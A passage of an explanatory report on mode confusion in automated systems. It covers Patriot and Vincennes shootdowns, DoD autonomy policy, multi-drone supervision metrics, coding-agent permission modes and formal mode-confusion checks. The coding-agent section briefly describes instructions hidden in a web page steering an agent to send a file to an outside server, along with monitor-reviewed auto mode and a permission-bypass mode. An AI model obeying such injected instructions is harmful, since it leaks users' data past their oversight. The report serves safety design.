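The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot's operating rules, displays and software were poorly suited to this war. They suited heavy missile attacks, in which a largely automatic system and a crew that trusts it make sense. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 0.005 per cent. But there were only nine real targets, so two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, ended in the shootdown of a friendly aircraft. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles and the batteries had made the same two errors, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent. These figures are rough, because many of the flights never came near a battery and only errors that ended in a launch are counted. Still, a crew that had learned to trust the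 system in exercises full of simulated missiles would have underestimated the chance that an engagement in Iraq would hit a friendly aircraft.

The Army's training made this worse. The British board found that the crew that fired on the Tornado was fully trained, but that the training had taught them to recognise generic threats, not to spot false alarms. The Army's inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills". Hawley argues that such drills leave operators, like the software, able to handle the expected case and little else.

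Better training does not solve the problem of staying alert. In the e-mail that started the Army Research Laboratory's review, Major General Michael Vane asked how a crew could stay alert through almost 24 hours of boredom and then cope with one minute of panic. Hawley and colleagues cite vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch a quiet display for more than about half an hour. They also cite an experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman in which more reliable automation did more harm when it failed.

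### More human control, and its limits

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of major system actions, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted to fix Mode 4, which was already well known to perform poorly in exercises, and to improve how air-defence systems share data. It wanted to keep automation. All nine missiles that threatened the defended areas were engaged, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so.

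Hawley is less hopeful about human oversight, though he too accepts that a crew approving every shot could not cope with a mass missile attack. He thinks people are very poor at monitoring a machine and stepping in at the right moment, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because people are reasonably good at deciding whether to approve a doubtful track when the evidence is on the screen, but much worse at watching for the one wrong launch in a month.

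After the F/A-18 was lost in 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This change to the orders was the quickest one made that year. It protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission. Although luckily no more missiles came, Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight.

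The Army later added checks to its chain of command and began teaching trainees how to question the computer's classification. In 2017, Hawley thought that training was still too short and that soldiers left the job before they became proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events didn't follow the script.

### USS *Vincennes*, where people decided to fire

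Fifteen years earlier, on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The launch was not automatic. *Meaning-less Human Control* discusses the case alongside the Patriot shootdowns in its chapter on human operators' role in targeting decisions.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, could engage targets automatically, but that morning Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. His ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when his crew told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and speeding up. The aircraft was in fact an Airbus that had just taken off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, and the ship's recordings show that it was climbing.

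The large screens in front of the captain showed each aircraft as a symbol with a track number and a line for its course and speed, but they did not show altitude. An operator had to select the track and read its altitude as a number on a small display, which had no arrow or rate to indicate a climb or descent. To learn the trend during a battle, the operator had to remember one reading and compare it with a later one.

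Track numbers were another source of confusion. The *Vincennes* first gave the airliner the number 4474. When the system merged the airliner's track with one from a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, the number changed to 4131, and 4474 later went to a distant American aircraft. Some analysts suspect that a crew member called up the old number and read out the wrong aircraft's altitude, but nobody has proved this.

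The IFF reading was wrong too. An operator reported a military code that the crew associated with F-14s, but the recordings show only a civilian reply from the airliner. The Navy's investigators thought he had probably left the interrogator's range set to the airport, which military aircraft also used, after the airliner had flown on.

#### Stress or design

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and had supplied correct data. It attributed the errors largely to stress and to what it called "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit the evidence to it. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the report but also recommended improving the displays so that a commander could take in vital data such as altitude more easily.

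The argument that stress caused the error is that the crew could have read the correct number. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and intelligence reports had led the crew to expect trouble. The captain of the *Sides*, who was watching the same aircraft, did not think it was a threat.

Critics of the design reply that stress is normal in a warship's combat centre, so a display that makes operators rely on memory and subtraction will fail when it matters most. An upward arrow beside the airliner's symbol would have been a small addition. But it would not have corrected the false IFF report, and a crew convinced that they were under attack might have explained the arrow away. The Navy's explanation accounts well for several people making errors in the same direction, and the display design explains why those errors went uncontradicted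 for so long.

The *Vincennes* also shows that requiring a human decision at the end of the sequence, as approval mode does, may not protect against the crew's own errors. The computer had the altitude right, but the crew misreported it, whereas in Iraq the computer misclassified tracks and the crews believed it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense sets its policy for such weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The first edition, issued in November 2012, defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and it listed "human-machine interaction failures" among the causes of unintended engagements, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

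The directive requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, to give them feedback on the system's status, and to provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

A weapon like Patriot in automatic mode counts as "operator-supervised" because a person can step in and stop it. When such weapons defend a crewed base or ship against sudden or massed attacks, the directive exempts them from its special review by senior officials, but not from the interface requirements.

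The department issued a revised edition on 25 January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that it grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee the process, but set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. A larger change may follow. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The 2023 edition was still in force on 24 July, when Just Security described the update as pending. The deadline was 3 September, so it is worth checking for a newer edition before relying on the exact wording.

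#### What the wording leaves open

The three interface requirements are sensible, but they set no measurable thresholds, such as how quickly an operator must be able to name the active mode or how many trained crews must stop a wrong launch in a test. The Patriot of 2003 could arguably have met all three as written. Its operators were certified, its crews could find out the engagement mode, and the procedure for making a launcher ready was clear enough for them to carry it out at once. But the tactical director had no reminder of what that procedure would do in the batteries' current mode.

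Hawley makes a similar criticism from experience. For roughly 20 years before he wrote, air-defence systems had been required to be under "positive human control", a term nobody had clearly defined. He saw the requirement have little effect on how the Army developed or used the systems. Officials could claim to comply, he writes, with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

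Other critics address policy rather than console design. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Just Security argues that people routinely confuse the directive's categories, and doubts that the categories are precise enough for new kinds of platform and target. CSIS wants the definition to cover all the software used from detecting a target to striking it. That could matter for interfaces, because a program that only recommends targets may influence an operator's decision as much as Patriot's missile symbol did.

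Military doctrine may be moving from humans approving actions towards humans vetoing them. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV, targeting guidance approved in April 2026 describes current systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions" and envisages future systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. People monitoring AI-initiated actions would need to know how many seconds they have left to stop one, but none of the directive's three interface requirements covers this.

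## One operator supervising many vehicles or software agents

Most of the operators described so far were supervising one machine and still lost track of its mode. An operator with ten drones has ten modes to track. One drone may be following its route, another holding position because it has lost its GPS signal, and a third flying home on a low battery. If each drone changes mode once every five minutes, a mode change occurs somewhere in the fleet every 30 seconds on average, usually while the operator is looking at a different drone.

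A command that suits one vehicle can endanger another. If the operator selects the whole fleet and presses "resume mission", a drone already on its route carries on as before, but one without GPS may set off without a reliable position, and one returning home with a low battery may turn around and resume its route.

The U.S. Department of Defense has long wanted one person to manage several vehicles and missions. For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned systems about what such a supervisor would need. They found that existing displays already failed to meet operators' needs, and noted the limited success of earlier attempts to have one operator control more than one Predator.

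### Estimating how many vehicles one person can handle

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can control at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich proposed it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* as a way to measure how much attention a robot demands. The usual estimate depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up to that level.

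vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each drone can run alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one operator can supervise an estimated 120 / 30 + 1 = 5 drones. After helping the first drone, the operator has 120 seconds to help the other four and gets back to the first just as it needs help again.

With five drones the operator has no free time, because five 30-second interactions fill the 150-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which performance fell significantly when operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Three drones would keep this operator busy for 60 per cent of the cycle and four for 80 per cent, so three is the safer number.

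Cummings and Mitchell also add waiting time to the interaction time in the formula, because a drone that needs help may have to wait while the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed the problem. If each drone waits 30 seconds, the estimate becomes 120 / (30 + 30) + 1 = 3. This correction is cautious because it counts waiting as time that occupies the operator, although the operator may be able to help another drone while the first one waits. Even so, they present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction.

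#### Where the estimate fails

Both versions assume that the vehicles are identical and work independently. They also use average times, so they don't account for moments when several vehicles need help at once. Suppose all five drones lose their GPS signal together as they fly between tall buildings. The operator spends 30 seconds on each, so the last drone waits two minutes. If a drone can hold position safely for only 60 seconds, the operator reaches only three in time. Vehicles that work together cause a similar problem. If two robots are carrying one long pipe, the operator cannot neglect either while helping the other.

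Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first measured it by giving a simulated robot a random starting point and goal, then timing it until it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. Users redirected a robot early when they saw a dead end coming, or gave it shorter tasks because they did not trust it. The measurement also ignored time when a robot was working while its user watched.

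They therefore switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Fan-out is activity time divided by interaction time. The two formulas agree if the vehicle keeps working while the operator interacts with it, as a car does while its driver steers. In that case, activity time in the example would be 150 seconds and fan-out would still be 5. If the drone is idle during the interaction, activity time is 120 seconds and fan-out is 4.

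Interaction time tends to grow with fleet size. Olsen and Wood divide it into deciding which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. Deciding takes longer with more robots, and recalling takes longer when the robots are in different situations. Checking a vehicle's mode is part of recalling what it was doing. If these checks raise the interaction time from 30 to 40 seconds, the estimated number of vehicles one person can manage falls from 5 to 4. A trial with two or three vehicles is therefore likely to overstate that number.

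### Problems that nobody noticed

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting in a simulated attack on enemy air defences. Each of their 12 participants supervised four drones in two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unplanned changes to the mission and the other with 13. Three participants used each of four planning displays. The simplest display was a table of times. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

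Drones waited an average of 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed their problem, against 35 seconds when they were in a queue. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. When the researchers included waiting in the formula, the estimated number of drones per operator in the harder session fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. The most automated version had the smallest drop.

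One display highlighted busy periods in the coming minutes and suggested ways to reschedule them. It seems to have distracted its users in the harder session, when they became absorbed in improving the schedule and overlooked drones that needed immediate help. Each display had only three users, so this could partly reflect who they were.

The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing else. They did not directly test mode awareness, meaning whether the operator knew what mode the drone was in.

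### Displays for a whole fleet

If most of the waiting comes from problems that nobody has noticed, the display should mainly help the operator notice them. A common design is a fleet summary that gives each vehicle one line and highlights only those that need attention. This saves the operator from checking every vehicle in turn, but it can miss a problem if the vehicle's reports are wrong or incomplete. For example, a summary built from the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot data would have listed the ship as normal until it hit the shoal.

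Each line also needs a mode label, in the same place and with the same wording for every vehicle. Like the lamp in a mode button, the label should show the vehicle's actual mode, taken from its latest report, not the last mode commanded. If the data link is slow or broken, the label should also show how old the report is.

When several vehicles request help, the station can queue their requests. It is usually best to put the vehicle that can wait the least time first. Suppose drone A requests help that must begin within 90 seconds, and drone B then requests help that must begin within 20. If each takes 30 seconds, an operator who helps A first will get to B 10 seconds late, but one who helps B first will still have plenty of time to get to A.

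The operator also has to switch attention between the whole fleet and a single vehicle without losing track of either. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface designed to make this easier during building inspections by drone. The operator wears a mixed-reality headset, which overlays computer graphics on a view of the room, and sees a three-dimensional model of the buildings with miniature drones flying around it. A flat map and a text board showing every drone's status float beside the model.

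An early version zoomed in on the selected drone, turned the model to match and followed the drone. Pilots said this made them lose sight of the wider mission, so the final version zooms more gently and marks the drone with an indicator. An operator can fly only one drone by hand at a time, while the others carry on by themselves, return home or hold position if something goes wrong. The drone under manual control turns yellow on the model and the map, and its label on the status board changes to "Manual".

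Instead of flying a drone by hand, the operator can draw a new route for it. When the drone reaches the end of the route, it goes back to choosing its own inspection work. This indirect mode change could still surprise the operator, because the model shows the drone's progress along the route only while the operator has that drone selected.

### What the recent experiments measured

Six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, tested FleetScape with 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones. Each run had a seven-minute limit. The researchers paused each run three times, hid the display and asked the pilots about the mission and the drones. Afterwards the pilots rated their workload. The last row of the table is calculated from the row above it.

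| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Score on mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

The pilots' knowledge of individual drones fell sharply when the number of drones rose from five to ten, but their understanding of the overall mission declined less. With five drones they improved routes by hand, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone and dealt with alerts. One pilot called five comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator.

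The lower output per drone in the largest fleet is harder to interpret, because some drones may have been running out of work. Fifteen drones covered about 90 per cent of the buildings' 532 inspection points. Task saturation, as Olsen and Wood call it, would have reduced each drone's output even with a perfect operator.

Before the trial, Xu and colleagues had estimated a fan-out of 10.6. In their simulation, a drone needed attention about every 263 seconds for about 25 seconds, so ten drones would keep the operator busy about 94 per cent of the time. The researchers treat the estimate as an upper limit and consider five to ten drones more realistic, because delays and poor video would lengthen interactions outside a simulator.

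Of the recent studies, this one comes closest to measuring mode awareness. Pilots had to say how many drones had stopped flying automatically and why, and one possible reason was that the pilot had taken manual control. But they did not have to name each drone's mode, and the study has no separate score for mode awareness. Xu and colleagues report that the display clarified changes of control mode, but they base this on interviews with pilots who had all used the same display, without a comparison.

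#### Ground vehicles and drones

A mixed fleet is harder to supervise because the operator has to switch between vehicles that move differently. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, compared self-driving ground vehicles with drones, but never showed the two together. In each trial, the participant watched one vehicle as up to three others closed in on it. The 18 participants used screens, a vest that vibrated to show where the hazards were, or both.

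Participants rated their own awareness and workload after each trial. With screens alone, average awareness was 21.3 for the ground vehicle and 16.0 for the drone. With the vest, the drone average rose to 21.5, whether or not the screens were on. Workload was higher for the drone than for the ground vehicle, but did not differ significantly between the three kinds of display.

The drone task was harder by design, so the results do not establish that drones in general are harder to watch. Hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights for the drone, compared with eight positions on one level for the ground vehicle. People can also feel well informed and be wrong, and the study's outcome measures did not include the accuracy of participants' spoken descriptions of the hazards. The experiment measured general awareness and workload, not mode awareness, and it cannot show how switching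 between a ground vehicle and a drone affects an operator.

#### Uncrewed boats

Research on uncrewed surface vessels is at an earlier stage. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Current Usability Methods Viable for Unmanned Surface Vehicles?*, interviewed nine engineers and users and observed 48 hours of fieldwork, which involved detecting harmful algae, inspecting hidden underwater pipes and surveying the bed of a waterway after construction.

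A study based on interviews and observations concluded that current systems suit beginners poorly in changing waters, where operators must decide quickly with uncertain information. The study was not an experiment, so it gives no score for mode awareness or workload. It is most useful for deciding what a later experiment should test.

### Software agents that ask or act alone

A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that writes software by editing files and running commands on a developer's computer. Like a drone, it can work alone for a while and then need attention, and a developer can have several running at once. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a current example. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that a permission mode sets which actions the agent can take without asking the user first.

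In Manual mode, which resembles Patriot's approval mode, the agent asks permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model, rather than the user, reviews the actions. According to Anthropic, routine actions go ahead without interruption, while the system blocks and reports destructive or suspicious ones. This is a form of management by exception, but a program decides what counts as an exception, and the user gets no countdown in which to veto an ordinary action.

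Auto mode lengthens the agent's neglect time, but that may not let a developer run more agents. Suppose an agent in Manual mode asks a question every two minutes and the developer needs 30 seconds to answer. By the fan-out formula, the developer could run five agents. In auto mode the agent might work for 20 minutes, but if the developer then needs five minutes to check what it did, the developer could still run only five. These numbers are invented. Olsen and Wood developed their version of fan-out for robots, so applying it to software is an extrapolation.

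#### Showing and changing the mode

In a terminal window, the developer presses Shift+Tab to step through the modes in a fixed order, which Anthropic's *permission modes* lists as auto, "default", "acceptEdits" and "plan". The "default" mode appears to be the one labelled Manual on screen. The accept-edits mode lets the agent edit files without asking, and plan mode is for reading the code and proposing changes. In the VS Code editor, the developer changes mode with a mode indicator instead, and in the desktop app with a mode selector.

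A status bar in the terminal names the active mode and shows Manual in grey. An illustration from Anthropic shows "auto mode on" in yellow below the input field, with a reminder of which keys change the mode. The label stays in one place and uses words as well as colour, but the developer still has to read it, and pilots often overlook the mode labels in their cockpits.

The mode that Shift+Tab selects depends on the agent's current mode. A developer who believes the agent is in Manual and wants plan mode will press the keys twice. If the agent is actually in auto, two presses select accept-edits, and the agent can start changing files when the developer expected only a plan. A menu that names each mode avoids this error because choosing "plan" always selects plan mode.

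The cycle can also differ between sessions. According to the unofficial *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), starting a session with certain settings adds a mode that bypasses permissions between plan and auto. One press from plan mode can therefore lead to auto in one window and bypass in another. The handbook adds that plan mode normally blocks edits to source code until the user approves the plan, but not in an interactive terminal session where bypass is available. A developer who sees that a session is in plan mode could therefore still be wrong about whether the agent can edit the code.

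#### The mode at the start of a session

A developer can be wrong about the mode from the moment a session starts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the preview launch, when developers had to enable auto mode before they could select it. According to the handbook, from version 2.1.283 sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode unless another setting applies. People who learned the tool earlier may still expect it to ask before acting. The name "default" adds to the confusion because it no longer refers to the mode in which most sessions start.

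Some sessions still start in Manual because auto is not the default for the organisation. According to Anthropic's documentation, the terminal then displays a notice but VS Code does not. A developer who expects auto mode might leave such a session running over lunch and return to find the agent waiting at its first question, which wastes an hour but does no damage. Expecting Manual when the session is in auto is more serious, because the developer may give a loosely worded instruction and count on checking each step.

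### Whether users know which mode is active

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that tested whether users of coding agents know which permission mode is active. Researchers have begun to study how people respond when an agent asks for permission.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) examines how software practitioners understand and decide on individual agent requests to change files, run commands or share data. It notes that no earlier study had looked at these decisions as they arise during development. It also cites research that found people pay less attention to a security warning after seeing it many times. Manual mode carries the same risk. A developer who has approved 50 harmless commands may approve the next one without reading it, even if they know the agent is in Manual mode.

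*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey that asked each developer about reviewing the code an agent writes and approving the actions it takes. Approving actions matters because their effects may never appear in the finished code. An agent might send a file to an outside server and leave the program unchanged. Instructions hidden in a web page or document that the agent reads can steer it towards such an action. A developer who wrongly believes the agent is in Manual mode could review all the code carefully and still miss what the agent did.

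Studies of permission requests are poorly suited to detecting that mistake because they begin when a request appears on the screen. In auto mode, most actions produce no request, so the screen looks much the same as it does in Manual mode when the agent is only reading files.

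## Finding mode problems before a system enters service

Designers can look for confusing modes before they do harm, first by analysing the mode logic before the console is built, and later by watching people use a prototype. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) cites an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots, published in 1999, in which 73 per cent of respondents had at some time selected a wrong mode by accident and 61 per cent agreed that some things about the automation still surprised them.

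### Comparing the machine with what the operator expects

Asaf Degani, whose cruise control surprised him on the exit ramp, later developed a checking method with the computer scientist Michael Heymann. It tests whether the display and instructions give an operator enough information to predict what the machine will do.

An analyst first describes the machine as a list of states, one for each mode, and the transitions between them. For each transition, the analyst records the event that causes it and the mode that follows. The analyst then notes what the display shows in each state. A second list describes the machine as the operator understands it from the manual and training, with only the states that the display lets the operator tell apart.

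Next, the analyst runs the two lists together, starting from a pair of states that agree. The analyst applies every possible event to both and writes down the resulting pair, then repeats this for each new pair until no more appear. It is a problem if the machine is in a different mode from the one the operator expects, ignores an input that the operator expects to work, or changes in a way that is missing from the operator's list.

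The analyst also has to decide which modes the operator must tell apart for the task. An operator does not need to know, for example, which of two identical computers is running the autopilot.

Andre and Degani had already applied much of this reasoning to the cruise control. They called the car non-deterministic because the same action in what looked like the same state could have two different results.

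### An invented vehicle with three modes

Suppose a small inspection drone has three modes. In Manual it follows the operator's stick, in Hold it hovers, and in Return it flies home and lands. The table gives the mode that follows each event.

| Event | From Manual | From Hold | From Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator presses "Hold" | Hold | Hold | Return |
| The battery runs low | Manual | Return | Return |
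| The operator moves the stick | Manual | Manual | Return |

The display shows MANUAL in Manual mode and AUTO in both Hold and Return. According to the instructions, operators move the stick to take control from AUTO. The operator's list therefore has only two modes, Manual and Auto, and in that list moving the stick always leads to Manual.

Three actual modes and two expected ones make six possible pairs. If the drone starts in Manual, events can produce four of them.

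| Actual mode | Display | Operator expects | How the pair arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | MANUAL | Manual | The drone starts here |
| Hold | AUTO | Auto | The operator presses "Hold" |
| Return | AUTO | Auto | The battery runs low in Hold |
| Return | AUTO | Manual | The operator then moves the stick |

In the last pair, the operator expects Manual and the drone stays in Return. If a crane is on the way home, the operator will push the stick to steer around it, but the drone will keep flying towards the crane. The display still shows AUTO, so an operator who looks again can tell that something is wrong, but not whether the stick has failed or the drone's mode doesn't respond to it. The officers on *Manawanui* had the same problem with their thrusters.

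The design fault exists before the operator touches the stick. Hold and Return look the same, and the operator expects them to behave the same way, but moving the stick has a different result in each mode.

One repair is to make the display show HOLD or RETURN instead of AUTO and to explain in the instructions that the stick does nothing in Return. The operator's list then has the same three modes as the machine, and running the two together produces only matching pairs. This result assumes that the operator reads the new label when it appears. An operator who misses the change from HOLD to RETURN will still move the stick and expect Manual.

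The other repair is to let the stick take control in Return as well. The original instructions are then true, and the bad pair cannot arise even if the operator never looks at the display. But a knock on the stick can interrupt a drone flying home on a low battery. AUTO also still covers two modes, which does not matter for taking control but means that an operator filming a bridge cannot tell when the drone is about to leave it. A designer could sensibly make both repairs and require a firm push on the stick in Return.

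### Model checking an airliner's autopilot

An analyst can work through four pairs by hand, but an autopilot has far more. In model checking, a program explores every state a design can reach and reports any sequence of events that breaks a stated rule. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applies this method to a known problem with the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner.

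The problem had appeared in a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One captain, climbing to 5,000 feet, had set that altitude on the autopilot panel, which armed "altitude capture", the function that stops a climb at the selected height. At 4,000 feet, he switched to a different climb mode. Three seconds later the autopilot changed by itself to a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, which disarmed altitude capture.

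A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to climb faster. Earlier in the climb, this would only have changed how the aircraft reached 5,000 feet. Now it took the autopilot out of the levelling mode, and nothing was left to stop the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

The only sign that the autopilot had become vulnerable in this way was that "ALT" disappeared from the display of armed modes. Nobody could have read that change and stopped their hand in a tenth of a second, so a clearer label would probably not have helped this captain, and the mode logic had to change.

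Rushby's model left out speeds, altitudes and climb rates. It recorded which of four vertical modes was active and whether altitude capture was armed. For the pilot's expectations it needed only one yes-or-no item, whether the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude. The pilot's answer becomes yes on arming capture, and goes back to no on disarming it or on reaching the altitude. Rushby then stated a rule for the program to check:

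pilot expects the climb to stop = capture is armed or the levelling mode is active

The two sides must be both true or both false. The program found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the time. The sequence that produced it was to arm capture, come near the altitude and select vertical speed, which is what the captain had done.

Rushby was demonstrating the program on a problem he already knew about, and he wrote that he had no idea whether his model matched the real autopilot. He got a stronger result when he used the program to check proposed repairs.

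#### Repairs that created new surprises

Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, and Everett Palmer, who had reported the incident, had analysed the same problem by hand. They suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft was holding its new altitude. Rushby added their change to the model and reran the program after each further repair.

| Repair | Surprise that remained |
|---|---|
| Capture stays armed until the autopilot enters altitude hold | A pilot who presses "altitude hold" during the climb disarms capture without expecting to |
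| Pressing "altitude hold" no longer disarms capture | A pilot who presses the capture button again near the altitude disarms capture, but the aircraft still levels off |
| The autopilot ignores the capture button while it is levelling off | None |

Leveson and Palmer had not reported the first of these surprises, although they had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals. After the last repair, the program explored all seven reachable states and found no violation.

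Rushby wrote the last repair so that pressing the button changed neither the autopilot nor the pilot's expectation. But a real pilot who presses it might well believe that capture is now off. The pilot's expectation will match the autopilot only if the pilot knows that the button does nothing at that moment, which the program can't check.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flips the pilot's expectation at random, and the program then found many violations. When he added a light that shows when capture is armed and had the modelled pilot check it before every action, no pilot action led to a surprise. The light therefore gives pilots enough information if they check it every time.

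### Six kinds of confusing design

An analyst also needs to know what to look for. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, used six categories of confusing design that Leveson and others had identified. The examples in the table come from accidents described earlier. Matching them to categories is a matter of judgement, and some examples would fit more than one.

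| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | The Air Inter panel showed an angle and a vertical speed with the same two digits |
| Inconsistent behaviour | A firm push disconnected the A300's autopilot in most modes, but not in go-around |
| Indirect mode change | The *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver changed to dead reckoning by itself |
| Limit on the operator's authority | The A300's land button would not cancel a go-around |
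| Unintended side effect | Selecting backup manual steering on the *McCain* removed the two-person safeguard |
| Lack of feedback | The MQ-9's thrust display in Nevada had no negative values to show reverse thrust |

Rodriguez and colleagues looked for these features in the descent logic of a flight management system. They based the logic on the pilot's guide for the MD-11 airliner but invented many details, so their findings do not apply to the real aircraft. If the aircraft was too fast as it approached an altitude with a speed limit, the system levelled it off. A message about the speed limit appeared, but the mode display did not change, so pilots had no way to know that the system was in a different mode.

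They also found that two messages looked like matching instructions, but only one required the pilot to act. When the aircraft was more than five knots too fast, "ADD DRAG" appeared and the pilot had to use the speed brakes. When it was more than five knots too slow, "REDUCE DRAG" appeared, but the pilot did not have to do anything because the system would add thrust if the speed fell further. This inconsistency stood out in the researchers' diagram of the pilot's tasks because one side had a step that the other lacked.

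Finally, they compared the pilot's guide with the design and found that the two gave different conditions for changing from cruise to early descent. A check like this needs no simulator or theory of the pilot's mind, and it might have exposed some of the omissions in the 777's manuals.

#### Checking every mode and every button

Joshi and colleagues turned several of the categories into questions that a program could answer about a typical flight guidance system, the part of an autopilot that works out how the aircraft should pitch and roll. One question was how the system could enter its roll mode. Pilots never select this mode directly, because it is the default when another mode switches off. The researchers started with 19 known ways into it and asked the program to prove that there were no others. The proof failed and revealed two more. None of the 21 seemed surprising afterwards, but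 people who knew the design well had not listed them all.

The same approach can expose a hidden mode, which changes how the system responds but does not appear on the display. Pressing one pilot's flight director switch could turn off the mode labels, depending partly on whether the other pilot's flight director was on. The pilot could see whether it was on only by looking at the other pilot's display. Joshi and colleagues did not think this was a serious source of confusion, but on Asiana 214 the combined position of two such switches determined whether the autothrottle would control the speed.

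Two of their checks would have caught the fault in the invented drone. In one, the program tries to prove that every operator input causes a visible change. Each exception is an ignored command, such as stick input in Return. In the other, it tries to prove that any two states with different modes have different displays. The flight guidance system passed this test, but the drone would fail it because Hold and Return share a label.

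### Applying the checks to a car standard

Designers can also check a written standard before anyone builds a product from it. Byrnes and Sturton, in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, examined the 2018 international standard for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed or a set distance behind the car in front. They tested whether the mode ever changes without any action by the driver, and whether the same action in the same mode always leads to the same next mode. They ran the second test in three versions, which differed in how much the driver would have to know, besides the mode and the action, to predict the next mode.

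A car that has stopped behind another may start again automatically, but the standard did not specify under what conditions or which of the two active modes the car should enter. The researchers therefore had to allow for either mode.

Byrnes and Sturton found 116 violations. To see which ones mattered, they simulated a driver who does the right thing for the mode he believes is active and corrects himself after a delay. If the car in front brakes, a driver who believes his car is holding a set speed will brake, but one who wrongly believes it is following the car in front will do nothing and may crash. They tried eight traffic situations and judged 62 of the 116 violations, just over half, to be potentially dangerous.

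These violations need to be examined, but many may need no repair. For example, adaptive cruise control is supposed to slow down behind another car without a command from the driver, yet the analysis counts that change of mode as a violation. The simulated driver also followed a simple table that the researchers had written. But the method considers every possible combination in a standard, and can do so before anyone has designed a dashboard.

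### Where the operator's beliefs come from

All of these analyses depend on the list of what the operator expects. If that list is wrong, the program may report surprises that no operator would have, or miss real ones. Leveson's group learned from an early study that they could not identify this kind of error with a model of the software alone, and had to add a model of the operator's view.

Rushby answers that the analyst doesn't need to know what any particular person believes. A plausible set of beliefs, perhaps taken from the training material, is enough to find a weakness, because the aim is to discover possible surprises, not to prove that there are none. This is reasonable for finding faults, but a clean result is reassuring only about the beliefs the analyst thought to test.

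Another option is to ask users. Bredereke, in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, worked out a user's understanding of an autonomous wheelchair from an interview, derived the wheelchair's actual behaviour from its program code, and used a model checker to compare the two. An interview can reveal beliefs that users were never taught, but people may describe a machine more accurately than they operate it, as some pilots did with the autothrottle in the Sarter and Woods experiment.

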